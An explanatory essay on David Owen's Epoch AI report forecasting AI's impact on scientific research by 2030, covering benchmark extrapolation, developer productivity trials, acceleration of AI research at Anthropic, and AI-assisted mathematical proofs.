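# David Owen's forecasts of what AI will do for scientific research by 2030

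## The report and how it makes its forecasts

Epoch AI's report *AI in 2030* forecasts what AI will be able to do by 2030 and how much that will change scientific research. Its author, David Owen, is a researcher at Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that studies trends in AI. His earlier work covers how predictable language models' test scores are, what it costs to train the largest models, and what AI researchers expect from automating their own field. The report extends current trends to 2030 and applies them to software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather forecasting.

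Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, commissioned the report. Owen (2025) summarised it in *What will AI look like in 2030?* on 16 September 2025, the day it was released. Both texts carry a notice that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily DeepMind's. DeepMind has a stake in the conclusions, since AI for science is one of its stated aims and AlphaFold, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is among the report's main examples. But Owen took the test scores from public leaderboards and developers' announcements, and the curve-fitting is simple enough for a sceptical reader to redo.

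### The scaling premise

Owen starts from the premise that AI improves mainly through scaling, which means using more computing power, along with the data, chips and electricity this requires. Training compute, the total calculation used to train a model, had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Five more years at the lower rate would multiply it by 4⁵, or 1,024, which matches the report's headline forecast that the largest models of 2030 would take about 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025. Owen compares the jump to the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4, two OpenAI language models released four years apart. By the estimate in the Epoch AI summary, a single training run would then use about 10²⁹ FLOP, on a cluster of chips costing over $100 billion.

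Better algorithms also contribute, mostly by putting more compute to use. Owen says the most likely causes of a break in the trend are a loss of investor confidence, tight government regulation, or shortages of chips and power. AI could also take over enough AI research to speed everything up. A year later, spending showed little sign of slowing. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year in November 2026 and OpenAI's threefold.

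Owen says explicitly that his methods can't predict when AI will match a skilled human at every cognitive task. The forecasts depend on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. Existing benchmarks may leave out the human tasks that are hardest for AI. For other tasks, there was no trend to extend. Owen's example, in September 2025, was proving a substantive new theorem without help. Researchers also don't know how much compute human-level AI would need, and their estimates based on the human brain and on evolution differ enormously. New methods can also arrive abruptly. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought sudden gains on several benchmarks.

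Owen offers a baseline forecast, a minimum to expect if current trends continue. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, goes further in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which argues that one to five more years of the same trends could be enough to bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for human-level AI. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* is more cautious than either, because it doesn't treat the continuation of current trends as the default. Its five scenarios fall into three groups, in which progress slows, continues or takes off.

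Owen also listed weaknesses that might remain in 2030: illogical fabrications, unreliable reasoning, poor use of long documents, and trouble acting independently in the real world. Fourteen months later, Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was "almost" AGI, on a definition limited to intellectual work at a computer. In Mollick's view, it still fell well behind people in parts of many tasks, but no longer because of simple errors and hallucinations. If this one user's assessment is right, some of the weaknesses on Owen's list were fading three years before 2030. That is consistent with Owen's forecast, which is a minimum, but the forecast could not have been used to predict when it would happen.

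### Turning test scores into dates

Besides benchmarks, Owen looks at how people already use AI and at what specialists in each field predict. Current use is good evidence that a tool helps, but it can be of little use in forecasting other kinds of tools. For example, programmers' heavy use of coding assistants is strong evidence that the assistants are useful, but only weak evidence about when AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps with little human direction, will be able to work alone. Specialists can describe how their work might change and which obstacles they foresee. Where no good benchmark exists, as in protein design, Owen relies on individual results.

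The dates, however, come from the benchmarks. Owen picks benchmarks that are clearly relevant to a research field and collects the published scores. He then discards most of them, keeping a score only if the model was plausibly the best in the world when it came out. The forecast is therefore about the best models, and weaker or cheaper ones do not lower it.

Owen then rescales what is left so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect paper scores 1:

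rescaled score = (raw score − chance score) / (perfect score − chance score)

Without this step, a multiple-choice test would overstate the models' ability, because guessing gets some answers right. The top of the scale is less certain than the bottom. Benchmark answer keys contain mistakes, so a perfect score may be unattainable, and for some benchmarks nobody knows the highest plausible score. Owen expects this to matter little as long as most scores are well below the top.

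Through the rescaled records Owen fits an S-shaped curve against time. The standard curve of this shape is the logistic:

s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here t₀ is the date at which the score passes one half, and k sets how steeply the curve climbs. The shape suits a test score, which cannot fall much below chance or rise above perfect and tends to move fastest in the middle. Owen draws a 90% prediction interval around the curve, a band that should contain nine out of ten new record scores if the model is right. The band allows for scatter around the curve, which Owen assumes is normally distributed, and for error in the fitted values. It does not allow for the chance that the curve is the wrong one, and Owen warns that the true uncertainty is larger.

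The procedure goes back to Owen's 2024 paper *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* According to the Epoch AI report, the paper found that once models start to beat random guessing on a benchmark, further scaling usually improves their scores fairly predictably. Before that point, it is hard to tell how much more compute they need to begin improving, so Owen extrapolates only from benchmarks on which scores have already begun to rise. Even then, much of the variation can remain unexplained. On GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, differences in training compute account for only about 45% of the variation in models' scores.

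Owen's method doesn't quite match his argument that compute drives progress, because his curve uses dates instead of compute. Time can stand in for compute while compute grows at a steady rate. If that growth slowed in 2028, the curve would keep climbing anyway, and someone would have to notice and correct it.

Suppose a test offers four choices per question, so guessing scores 25%. The best model scores 47.5%, and a year later a new best model scores 77.5%. The rescaled scores are (47.5 − 25)/75 = 0.30 and (77.5 − 25)/75 = 0.70. Taking the logarithm of the odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), where s is the rescaled score, turns the logistic curve into a straight line. The two values are −0.847 and +0.847, so the line climbs 1.695 a year. A rescaled score of 0.95, which one might count as solving the benchmark, corresponds to ln(19), or 2.944. The line has 2.944 − 0.847 = 2.097 left to climb, which takes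 2.097/1.695 = 1.24 years, or about 15 months after the second score.

A straight line through the same two points would reach 0.95 in seven and a half months and soon afterwards pass a perfect score, which is impossible. The logistic curve takes almost another year to climb from 0.95 to 0.99. It is also sensitive to each score. If the second model had scored 73.75% instead of 77.5%, the forecast date for 0.95 would be about four months later. Two points also fix the curve exactly, leaving no scatter from which to calculate a prediction interval, so a real forecast needs more points.

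### From capability to use

A benchmark is solved when the best systems score near the maximum, but that doesn't mean laboratories will use those systems. Owen sees four obstacles to deployment, meaning the regular use of a capability in real work.

The first potential obstacle is unreliability. Language models often do worse when someone slightly changes a familiar test question, and a system that fails unpredictably needs a person watching it. This matters less when the work is easy to check. For example, a system that often makes mistakes in mathematical proofs is still useful if a computer can verify them line by line. Owen expects unreliability to delay some uses but not to block them for long, because it has been declining.

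A new tool must also fit the workflow, and it tends to rearrange the tasks around it. Owen expects faster adoption where mistakes have minor consequences and feedback is quick. Literature searches meet both conditions better than wet-lab work, where people handle chemical or biological materials and may wait a long time for a result.

Deploying AI involves two kinds of cost. The first is the expense of changing how people work, which is hard to predict. For example, a biochemist who can predict a molecule's structure may save on experiments but then spend time deciding which ones are still necessary. The second is the price of running the model. Owen is optimistic about this price because the price of a given level of capability had been falling tenfold a year or faster. Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that, by October 2026, Epoch had found prices dropping faster than for any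 other transformative technology in history.

Owen also checks whether there would be enough chips. The world has about three billion workers, who work roughly a third of the time, and computers could in principle do about a quarter of their tasks remotely. If it took one H100, a standard Nvidia AI chip, to do one person's work, this would require 250 million of them. If current trends continue, the world will have the equivalent of 600 million by 2030, with at least half available to run models rather than train them. The margin is thin, but a hardware shortage seems unlikely to prevent widespread use.

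The fourth obstacle is a shortage of specialist data. Some data do not exist until someone installs a weather sensor or runs an experiment. This is less of a problem in software and mathematics, since computers can generate new problems and check the answers.

With these obstacles in mind Owen makes three claims about AI research assistants in 2030, in descending order of certainty:

1. Scientists will at least have assistants comparable to the coding assistants of 2025, able to find information, make suggestions in context and complete small, closed tasks. Owen calls this almost certain.
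2. Such assistants are likely to raise day-to-day productivity by at least 10–20% in work that involves no experiments. Owen carries this figure over from trials with software engineers.
3. The effect could be larger, because AI has improved since those trials.

These claims are modest compared with the projections of compute. They are even more modest in the Epoch AI summary, where the 10–20% gain comes "eventually" and "within tasks". Writing up results 15% faster, for example, would not by itself lead a chemist to produce 15% more research.

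### Objections

Few published responses discuss the report by name. Most of the useful tests of its reasoning come from people working independently on the same questions, many of them Owen's colleagues.

Critics have long complained that benchmarks misrepresent real work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give reasons why they might. Designers often base benchmarks on what earlier AI could not do rather than on human performance, and they favour problems that are easy to mark. Developers sometimes train their models to the test. Owen had already accepted much of this in his report, but he argued that people overfitted earlier benchmarks too, and real abilities still improved as AI solved them. A forecast from a flawed benchmark may therefore predict an ability too early, but it is still informative as long as some of the progress is real.

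Epoch has since tested that reply fairly directly. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and judged them by the standard it expects of staff. Hong and colleagues report that the top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. The institute's verdict on whether AI could do its jobs was "not yet" (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models in November. None met the employee standard, although two of them topped Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

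Eleven tasks from one institute are a narrow sample, and a score of 65% of the marks does not mean the models did two-thirds of the tasks properly. Still, they handled well-defined tasks reliably and failed on more open-ended ones, according to Epoch AI's page for Kelly Hong, the lead researcher. This is consistent with Owen's first claim, which concerns small, closed tasks, but it is evidence against reading "benchmark solved by 2027" as "job automated by 2027".

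Another objection is that Owen underrates how slowly technology spreads. Even after AI can do a task, its widespread use depends on training, management, law and habit. Owen concedes much of this. He notes that online sales took about a decade to catch up with what companies had invested in information technology in 1999, and he finds it hard to imagine AI rapidly accelerating half of all remote work by 2030. But he also points out that people have adopted AI faster than almost any earlier technology, and that potential profits give firms a strong reason to hurry.

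The evidence since then supports both sides. Stewart reports that the share of people using AI nearly every day has more than doubled, while Hong and colleagues observe that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. Many people in a laboratory can use AI without changing how the laboratory plans its experiments. Owen's case is weaker for AI's effects, where the evidence is adoption figures, revenue trends and judgement, than for its capabilities, where there are fitted curves with dates. The UK government treats adoption as a separate uncertainty in its scenarios, and it seems safer to read Owen's forecasts the same way.

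Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett raised a different objection some months before Owen's report appeared. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they argue that most of AI's value will come from outside research. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. By their estimate, private research and development supplied 0.2 percentage points of that, and public research brings the total to 0.4, roughly a fifth. About half came from giving each worker more equipment (capital deepening). They conclude that automating ordinary labour would raise growth more than automating research, because the economy spends about twenty times as much on ordinary labour as on research labour.

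They add that research is harder to automate than it looks. They judged that abstract reasoning alone would suffice for six of the 14 tasks in a standard description of a medical scientist's job, and for only one of the five most important. The other eight required things like handling materials, operating equipment or coordinating with others. By the time AI could do the whole job, it could do most other jobs as well.

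Owen cites this objection and largely agrees with it. He focuses on research because it has good benchmarks, its results are valuable, researchers adopt tools quickly, and the leading AI companies say they are aiming at it. He also notes that the growth figures somewhat understate the contribution of research, because equipment counted as capital first had to be invented. An MRI scanner makes a hospital more productive, for example, but it took decades of research to develop. The objection concerns how large AI's effect on science will be relative to its effect on everything else, so Owen's three claims could all come true even if most of the money comes from automating office work.

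The two sides place different emphasis on research into AI itself. If AI systems improved their own algorithms, each gain could speed the next, and research would matter far more than its past share of growth implies. Erdil and Barnett think this is unlikely to go far, since AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. They admit that nobody has a good estimate of how well ideas can substitute for experiments. Owen's forecasts also assume that algorithms and compute advance together, but he does not rule out rapid automation of AI research, and he treats it as a key way that progress could come sooner than every date in the report.

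## Software engineering

Owen expects software to face the fewest obstacles of any field. He gives it his best rating on all four deployment problems, mainly because programmers can catch mistakes quickly and easily, and many were already using AI at work by 2025.

### What the benchmarks measure

Owen's dates come from two benchmarks. One of them, SWE-bench Verified, collects problems reported in real projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. An AI system must change the code to fix the problem, and a unit test, a small program that checks one piece of behaviour, shows whether the fix works. Almost all the problems are small and involve one or two files. In September 2025 the best systems solved about 70% of them, and Epoch AI extrapolated that systems would solve the benchmark in 2026.

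RE-Bench tests research engineering, the programming that goes into AI research. Its tasks resemble the take-home tests that companies give job candidates, and each takes a person about eight hours. Progress was slower on RE-Bench, and Owen forecast that AI would solve it in 2027. Nobody knows the highest possible score, so he counted the low end of the estimates as 100%.

Owen forecasts that, if current trends continue, AI agents will by 2030 fix bugs, add features and write difficult scientific software on their own, as long as the problem is well defined. He cites a finding that the length of software task an agent can complete, at a given level of reliability, has been growing 3.3-fold a year. If agents could handle one-hour tasks in 2025, at that rate they would handle tasks of about 390 hours (3.3⁵), or nearly ten working weeks, by 2030. He doubts that cost will be an obstacle, because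 even if agents used four to five times as much computing power each year, prices falling tenfold a year would roughly halve the annual bill.

The forecast leaves out large, open-ended projects. Some benchmarks come closer to them than SWE-bench does. SWE-Lancer, for example, uses real freelance jobs worth hundreds or thousands of dollars and tests the finished program as a whole, which gives the agent fewer hints about how to write it. But Owen says that arguably no benchmark thoroughly covers truly open-ended projects, such as developing a new database from a general description of what it should do, so he has no benchmark trend to extrapolate for them.

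In 2026, agents moved far beyond eight-hour tasks when the work was easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of the year, AI will succeed half the time on software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, if the tasks are easy to verify and need few new ideas. Owen's forecast for 2030 now looks too cautious for that kind of work, but not for open-ended work, judging by Epoch's trials of AI on its own staff's tasks.

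### The 10–20% figure

Owen claims that AI assistants will make researchers at least 10–20% more productive. He bases this on field experiments that Cui and colleagues began in late 2023 with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. He admits that a mathematician's or theoretical biologist's work may be harder to automate than a programmer's, but he expects years of further progress to make up for that.

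The evidence was mixed even for programmers. Owen relied on a review of seven studies, six of which found that AI increased speed or output by 20–70%. The seventh, which Owen says has a claim to be the most thorough, found that AI made programmers about 20% slower. He nevertheless starts from 20%, the lowest gain in the six favourable studies. Because the seventh study's result falls below that, the "at least" in his claim is his own judgement and isn't established by the trials.

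METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, ran the seventh study between February and June 2025. It recruited experienced developers of open-source software, which anyone may use and change. The developers listed tasks from their own projects in advance, and METR decided at random which ones they could use AI for. It then compared the times. In August 2025 it began a second trial with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks between them. METR (2026) reported these results:

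| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Equivalent change in tasks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | −16% |
| Late 2025, returning | −18% | −38% to +9% | +22% |
| Late 2025, new | −4% | −15% to +9% | +4% |

The last column converts time per task into output. If a task takes 18% less time, a developer can do 1/0.82, or 1.22, times as many tasks in an hour.

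The later figures probably understate the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting anything that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Other people refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers also found it hard to report their hours when they worked on something else while an agent ran. METR calls the data "very weak evidence" for the size of any speed-up, and Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warned readers against citing the 18% as a finding. The speed-up across the whole trial was about 6%. In a reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), it ranged from 5% to 25% depending on the context.

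These results are compatible with Owen's 10–20% gain, but also with no gain. METR believes that AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, so Owen's claim is probably true of programmers by now. For other researchers, it still depends on an analogy with software engineering.

People's own estimates of how much AI helps them are unreliable, though easier to get than trial results. The developers in the first trial thought that AI had sped them up, but the trial found a slowdown. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a more robust lesson from that trial than the slowdown. Partly for this reason, METR (2026) gave little weight to a survey of Anthropic's staff that the company had used in a report on the risks of its models.

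### What AI researchers expected

A year before the Epoch report, Owen interviewed eight AI researchers from companies, non-profits and universities about automation in their own field (*Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen 2024). All eight expected engineering tasks, such as writing and debugging code, to drive automation over the next five years. They said that forming hypotheses and planning were just as important as engineering but took much less of their time.

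Participants disagreed about the pace of automation. Two thought agents would run experiments from plain-language instructions within five years, which might automate half or more of their current work. Two expected only modest help, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. The other four expected useful assistants that would fully automate few tasks.

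Owen also showed them sample tasks from tests then in development. In one, an agent had to replace a component of a language model with a more efficient version and measure the result. In another, it had to find a bug in code that runs calculations in parallel on a graphics chip. Six of the eight predicted that an agent able to pass such tests would automate a substantial share of their working hours. One estimated 60%, while another thought it would save only hours or days in a project lasting months.

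Suppose an agent did that 60% instantly and for free. The remaining 40% would take as long as before, so the researcher could finish 1/0.4, or 2.5, times as many projects. If checking the agent's work took a third of the time saved, each project would take 60% of the original time, and the researcher could finish only 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as many.

Checking an AI agent's work could easily take a long time. One interviewee pointed out that when an agent tries a method from a paper and reports failure, the researcher doesn't know whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake. AI experiments can also be expensive to run, so an agent that chooses them has to be very reliable. Owen compares supervising agents to managing junior engineers, who occasionally need a more experienced colleague to go through the details with them. The interviewees also doubted that AI could plan open-ended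 work, such as raising a model's score from 75% to 80% without instructions on how to do it.

### Code and progress at Anthropic

Anthropic's figures for 2026 suggest that the optimists among the eight were more accurate, at least for one leading company. In an October securities filing, the company reported that its model Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions in September. The amount of code per engineer per day was over 45 times the 2024 level. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic derived this share from ratings by its own models.

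Nobody concludes that Anthropic does 45 times as much research. When code is easy to produce, people ask for programs that they would never have paid an engineer to write, and a long program may do no more than a short one. In METR's second trial, some developers chose different kinds of tasks when they had agents, and some wrote different amounts of documentation or tests, so saving time on those tasks might not add the same amount of value. METR (2026) has since run a survey with separate questions on how much faster people work and how much more value they produce. Research also depends on experiments, which take time even when the code for them is written quickly.

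An outside estimate of the effect on Anthropic's progress is far below 45. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's general index of AI capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4.

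Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. If so, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times its previous rate. That increase is far more than 10–20%, but it measures how fast one company's models improve, not how much work a typical researcher gets done.

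Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The index also covers well-specified tasks, which suit AI best. Anthropic had little reason to inflate the number, though. It had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document.

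### Automating AI research

Owen acknowledges that automated AI research could make progress faster than he forecasts. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled. If the whole field kept up that doubled pace, the four years to the end of 2030 would bring as much progress as eight years at the old rate, and many of Owen's dates would be too late. Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures of AI capability had sped up since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models.

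In November 2026, Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo discussed how far AI could speed up its own development. Erdil, who argued while at Epoch that most of AI's value would come from uses outside research, now works at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly automates its own development. According to their host, Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, they agreed on more than he had expected. But Kokotajlo put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%, while Erdil put it at about 20%.

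Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate their research in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029. He thinks progress would then probably accelerate a great deal, and he expects current weaknesses, such as AI's need for enormous amounts of data, to disappear fairly quickly. Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop the acceleration, which gives this view some support. Patel adds that AI research suits current models better than mathematics does, because AI companies mostly want to know whether a method works, and a model can try huge numbers of methods without inventing a new theory.

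Erdil is skeptical of what he calls a software-only singularity, in which AI keeps improving itself with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data from outside. To get something like ten years of progress in six months, each improvement would have to make research efficient enough to produce the next, and this would have to continue through many factors of ten. He doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence in that, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Phil Trammell says in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* that millions of virtual researchers would still have to divide up their work and combine the results, which might limit how much they could achieve.

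METR's estimate can't settle the disagreement, because Erdil asks what would happen if computing power stopped growing, and Anthropic's was still growing rapidly while its models improved. If a laboratory kept the same chips for a year and still doubled its pace, that would be much stronger evidence for Kokotajlo.

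## Mathematics

Owen was less confident about mathematics than about software, because mathematics benchmarks are less like researchers' daily work. He forecast that, on current trends, AI could solve FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with checkable answers, as early as 2027. Such models would help mathematicians much as coding assistants were already helping programmers. They would flesh out proof sketches, find relevant results in the literature and help with formalisation, which means rewriting proofs in a language that a computer can check line by line. Owen gave no date for AI proving substantive results on its own, but in Epoch AI's report he called it "plausible" before 2030.

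### Why Owen distrusted the benchmarks

Most mathematics benchmarks in 2025 came from school exams and competitions. Models had largely solved AIME, an American competition with whole-number answers, and were improving fast on the US Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for proofs. But the practical value of a high Olympiad score is hard to judge. Contestants get questions that someone has already answered and that a gifted teenager can answer in a few hours, while researchers have to choose their own questions, some of which turn out to be hopeless.

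FrontierMath is closer to research, because mathematicians wrote its problems to resemble those a researcher might face early in a career. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. The model can run code while it works, and it submits a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number. A computer marks the answer right or wrong, and nobody marks the reasoning.

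Owen worried that models might find such answers by brute force. A far easier example is the sum of the first 1,000 odd numbers. A model can add up the first few, get the totals 1, 4, 9 and 16, and guess from the pattern that the answer is 1,000², or one million. The answer is correct, but the model hasn't proved it, and mathematicians mostly want the proof. FrontierMath's designers tried to rule out such shortcuts, but Owen wasn't sure that they had succeeded, because models were improving so quickly on problems that eminent mathematicians had called extremely hard.

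Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal, thought that in the near term the only way to solve the hardest problems without a real expert in the area was for someone like a graduate student in a related field to work with AI and algebra software. In 2024 he also compared OpenAI's model o1 to "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent" graduate student, and expected that one or two more rounds of improvement might produce a competent one. Richard Borcherds, another Fields medallist, guessed that AI would overtake people at research in about ten years. He reasoned loosely that it would not happen within a year but almost certainly would within a hundred.

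### FrontierMath in 2026

AI solved Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, slightly ahead of Owen's earliest date. Soon after the forecast, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of the tier's 48 problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. A later model, GPT-5.4 Pro, reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a table of Epoch's test runs, shows that GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private, or 97.6%, at the end of August 2026. GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 41 a month later.

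The later scores come from a corrected version of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has seen many of the problems, but this access is unlikely to explain the results. GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had not seen (55%) than on those it had seen (25%), though with so few problems the difference could be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95% even though its developer, Anthropic, has no such access.

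Owen's doubt about what a high score would mean has held up better. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) chose 68 problems that were still open in August 2026 from the hundreds associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. They gave five AI systems $300 per problem to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The test requires a complete proof, so spotting a numerical pattern is not enough. GPT-6 Astra, which had a nearly perfect score on Tier 4, solved two of the 68 problems (3%).

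The comparison is a little unfair to the model, since nobody had solved these problems before and AI had already removed some other Erdős problems from the open list. Two proofs is a low score, but the systems worked without human help, and Bloom had picked the problems for their interest as well as their difficulty. The proofs are therefore a fairly clean example of what Owen had called plausible before 2030.

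### Two Millennium Prize problems

The best-known results of 2026 concern the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. One asks whether a smooth flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. On 8 September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can, with speeds becoming infinite under a suitable smooth outside force.

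According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, they worked 880,000 hours in total, which would take one person roughly 440 years of full-time work. Several mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute as subject experts. The computing and electricity cost an estimated $10 million or more. Earlier AI results in mathematics had needed far more human help. Owen quotes a review of one such result from 2021, which found that people had to apply deep mathematical knowledge "at practically every stage".

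The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers occur. Write π(x) for the number of primes up to x, and li(x) for a standard estimate of that number, the integral of 1/ln t from 0 to x. The hypothesis is equivalent to a limit on the error of the estimate:

|π(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln x / (8π), for all x ≥ 2,657

The π on the right is the usual constant. There are about 37.6 billion primes below one trillion, and when x is one trillion, the formula limits the error to about 1.1 million, or 0.003%. Computers had confirmed limits like this for many particular values of x, but they could never check every value.

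Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, found with the company's model Claude. By Alpöge's account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the human role was to steer the search. Alpöge began in an easier setting, then looked for one in which two ideas could be combined, and Claude made a key suggestion near the end. Because the proof was a collaboration, it is weaker evidence than the Navier–Stokes result that AI can do such work by itself.

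Alpöge published the proof in Lean instead of writing a paper. It is 17 million lines long. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, estimates that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. The next day, independent mathematicians reported that several proof-checking programs had accepted every step. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, explains that Lean checks whether each step follows from the definitions and earlier results. People still have to check that the theorem in the file is the intended one, but this is manageable because the statement is only a few lines long.

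### Why there was no curve to extend

Owen's method could not have produced a date for any of this, because it needs scores that have begun to rise, and he knew of no such scores for proving new theorems.

The restriction is sensible, because any date Owen chose would have been a guess. Suppose that in 2025 the best model had tried 68 open problems and solved none. A model with a 0.5% chance on each problem would get that result 71% of the time, and one with a 0.01% chance would get it 99% of the time. On a logistic curve as steep as the one in the earlier worked example (1.695 a year in log-odds), scores would take about three years to rise from 0.5% to 50%, and about five and a half to get there from 0.01%. A score of zero barely distinguishes between the two starting points and gives no information about the steepness.

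Even a benchmark with a trend might not have predicted the famous proofs, because benchmarks measure how often a model succeeds across many problems on a fixed budget. OpenAI spent over 30,000 times as much on Navier–Stokes as each system's budget for an Erdős problem, and it needed to succeed only once. A laboratory that can choose its problem and spend millions will get some results years before the average score would suggest.

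Owen was not wrong, because his forecast was a minimum and a proof in 2026 falls within "before 2030". But the forecast was least informative about the development that mattered most. A mathematics department that had planned around the parts of it that had dates would have prepared for a good research assistant and been badly surprised. The Erdős test at least gives forecasters a score above zero. Once several record scores exist, they can start to apply Owen's method to open problems too.

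### What others expected

Expert forecasts for FrontierMath were no better. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 339 specialists from industry, universities and policy organisations. The median expert thought the best score would reach 75% by 2030, and only 23% of the experts expected at least 90%. The question covered Tiers 1–3, which are easier than the tier that AI solved in September 2026. The experts knew the best score at the time was 19%, and most still expected slower progress than Owen projected by extending the curve.

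The panel also estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. The median answer was 60%, but a quarter of the experts said less than 30% and another quarter said more than 81%. A summary by Victoria Bazir gives a figure of 20% for 2030. Events with a 20% chance happen fairly often, so one early success doesn't show that the panel judged badly. The wide spread of answers suggests that knowing the field did little to settle the question.

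Two of Owen's colleagues made more accurate predictions in 2025. On an Epoch AI podcast, Jaime Sevilla, the institute's director, and Yafah Edelman, its head of data and trends, discussed what AI might do by the end of the decade. One thought the most likely outcome was that AI would do the bulk of the work on one famous problem in mathematics or physics, after people had pointed it in the right direction. The other would "not be that surprised" if AI proved the Riemann hypothesis within five years. The first prediction is a good description of how Alpöge worked with Claude. Both speakers were reasoning from what AI is good at, not from a fitted curve, and their general optimism would have made their predictions less accurate if progress had stalled.

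### Which obstacles remain

Owen names several things that could slow AI down in mathematics. Many specialities have only a handful of papers, which may be too few for a model to learn from. Mathematicians also seldom publish their mistakes and dead ends, so training data contains little about how people solve open-ended problems. The proofs of 2026 are weak evidence about whether models can learn from so few papers, because generations of mathematicians have written about both Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. The FrontierMath scores are better evidence, because FrontierMath's problems cover most branches of modern mathematics. The lack of records of failed attempts matters less when a model can make its own attempts and have a computer check them.

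Mathematicians told Epoch that they also worried about cost, and few departments could spend $10 million on one theorem. But Stewart reports that David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch found that the price of a fixed level of AI performance has been falling by a factor of about 13 a year. At that rate, the same theorem would cost around $770,000 after one year and $59,000 after two.

Owen expected a flood of AI-generated results, some with subtle errors, to force mathematicians to formalise more of their work. In 2025 he rated AI's ability to formalise proofs for them as nascent. A year later Claude had helped to produce a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis. For results like this, checking the proof is now the easy part, contrary to what Owen feared.

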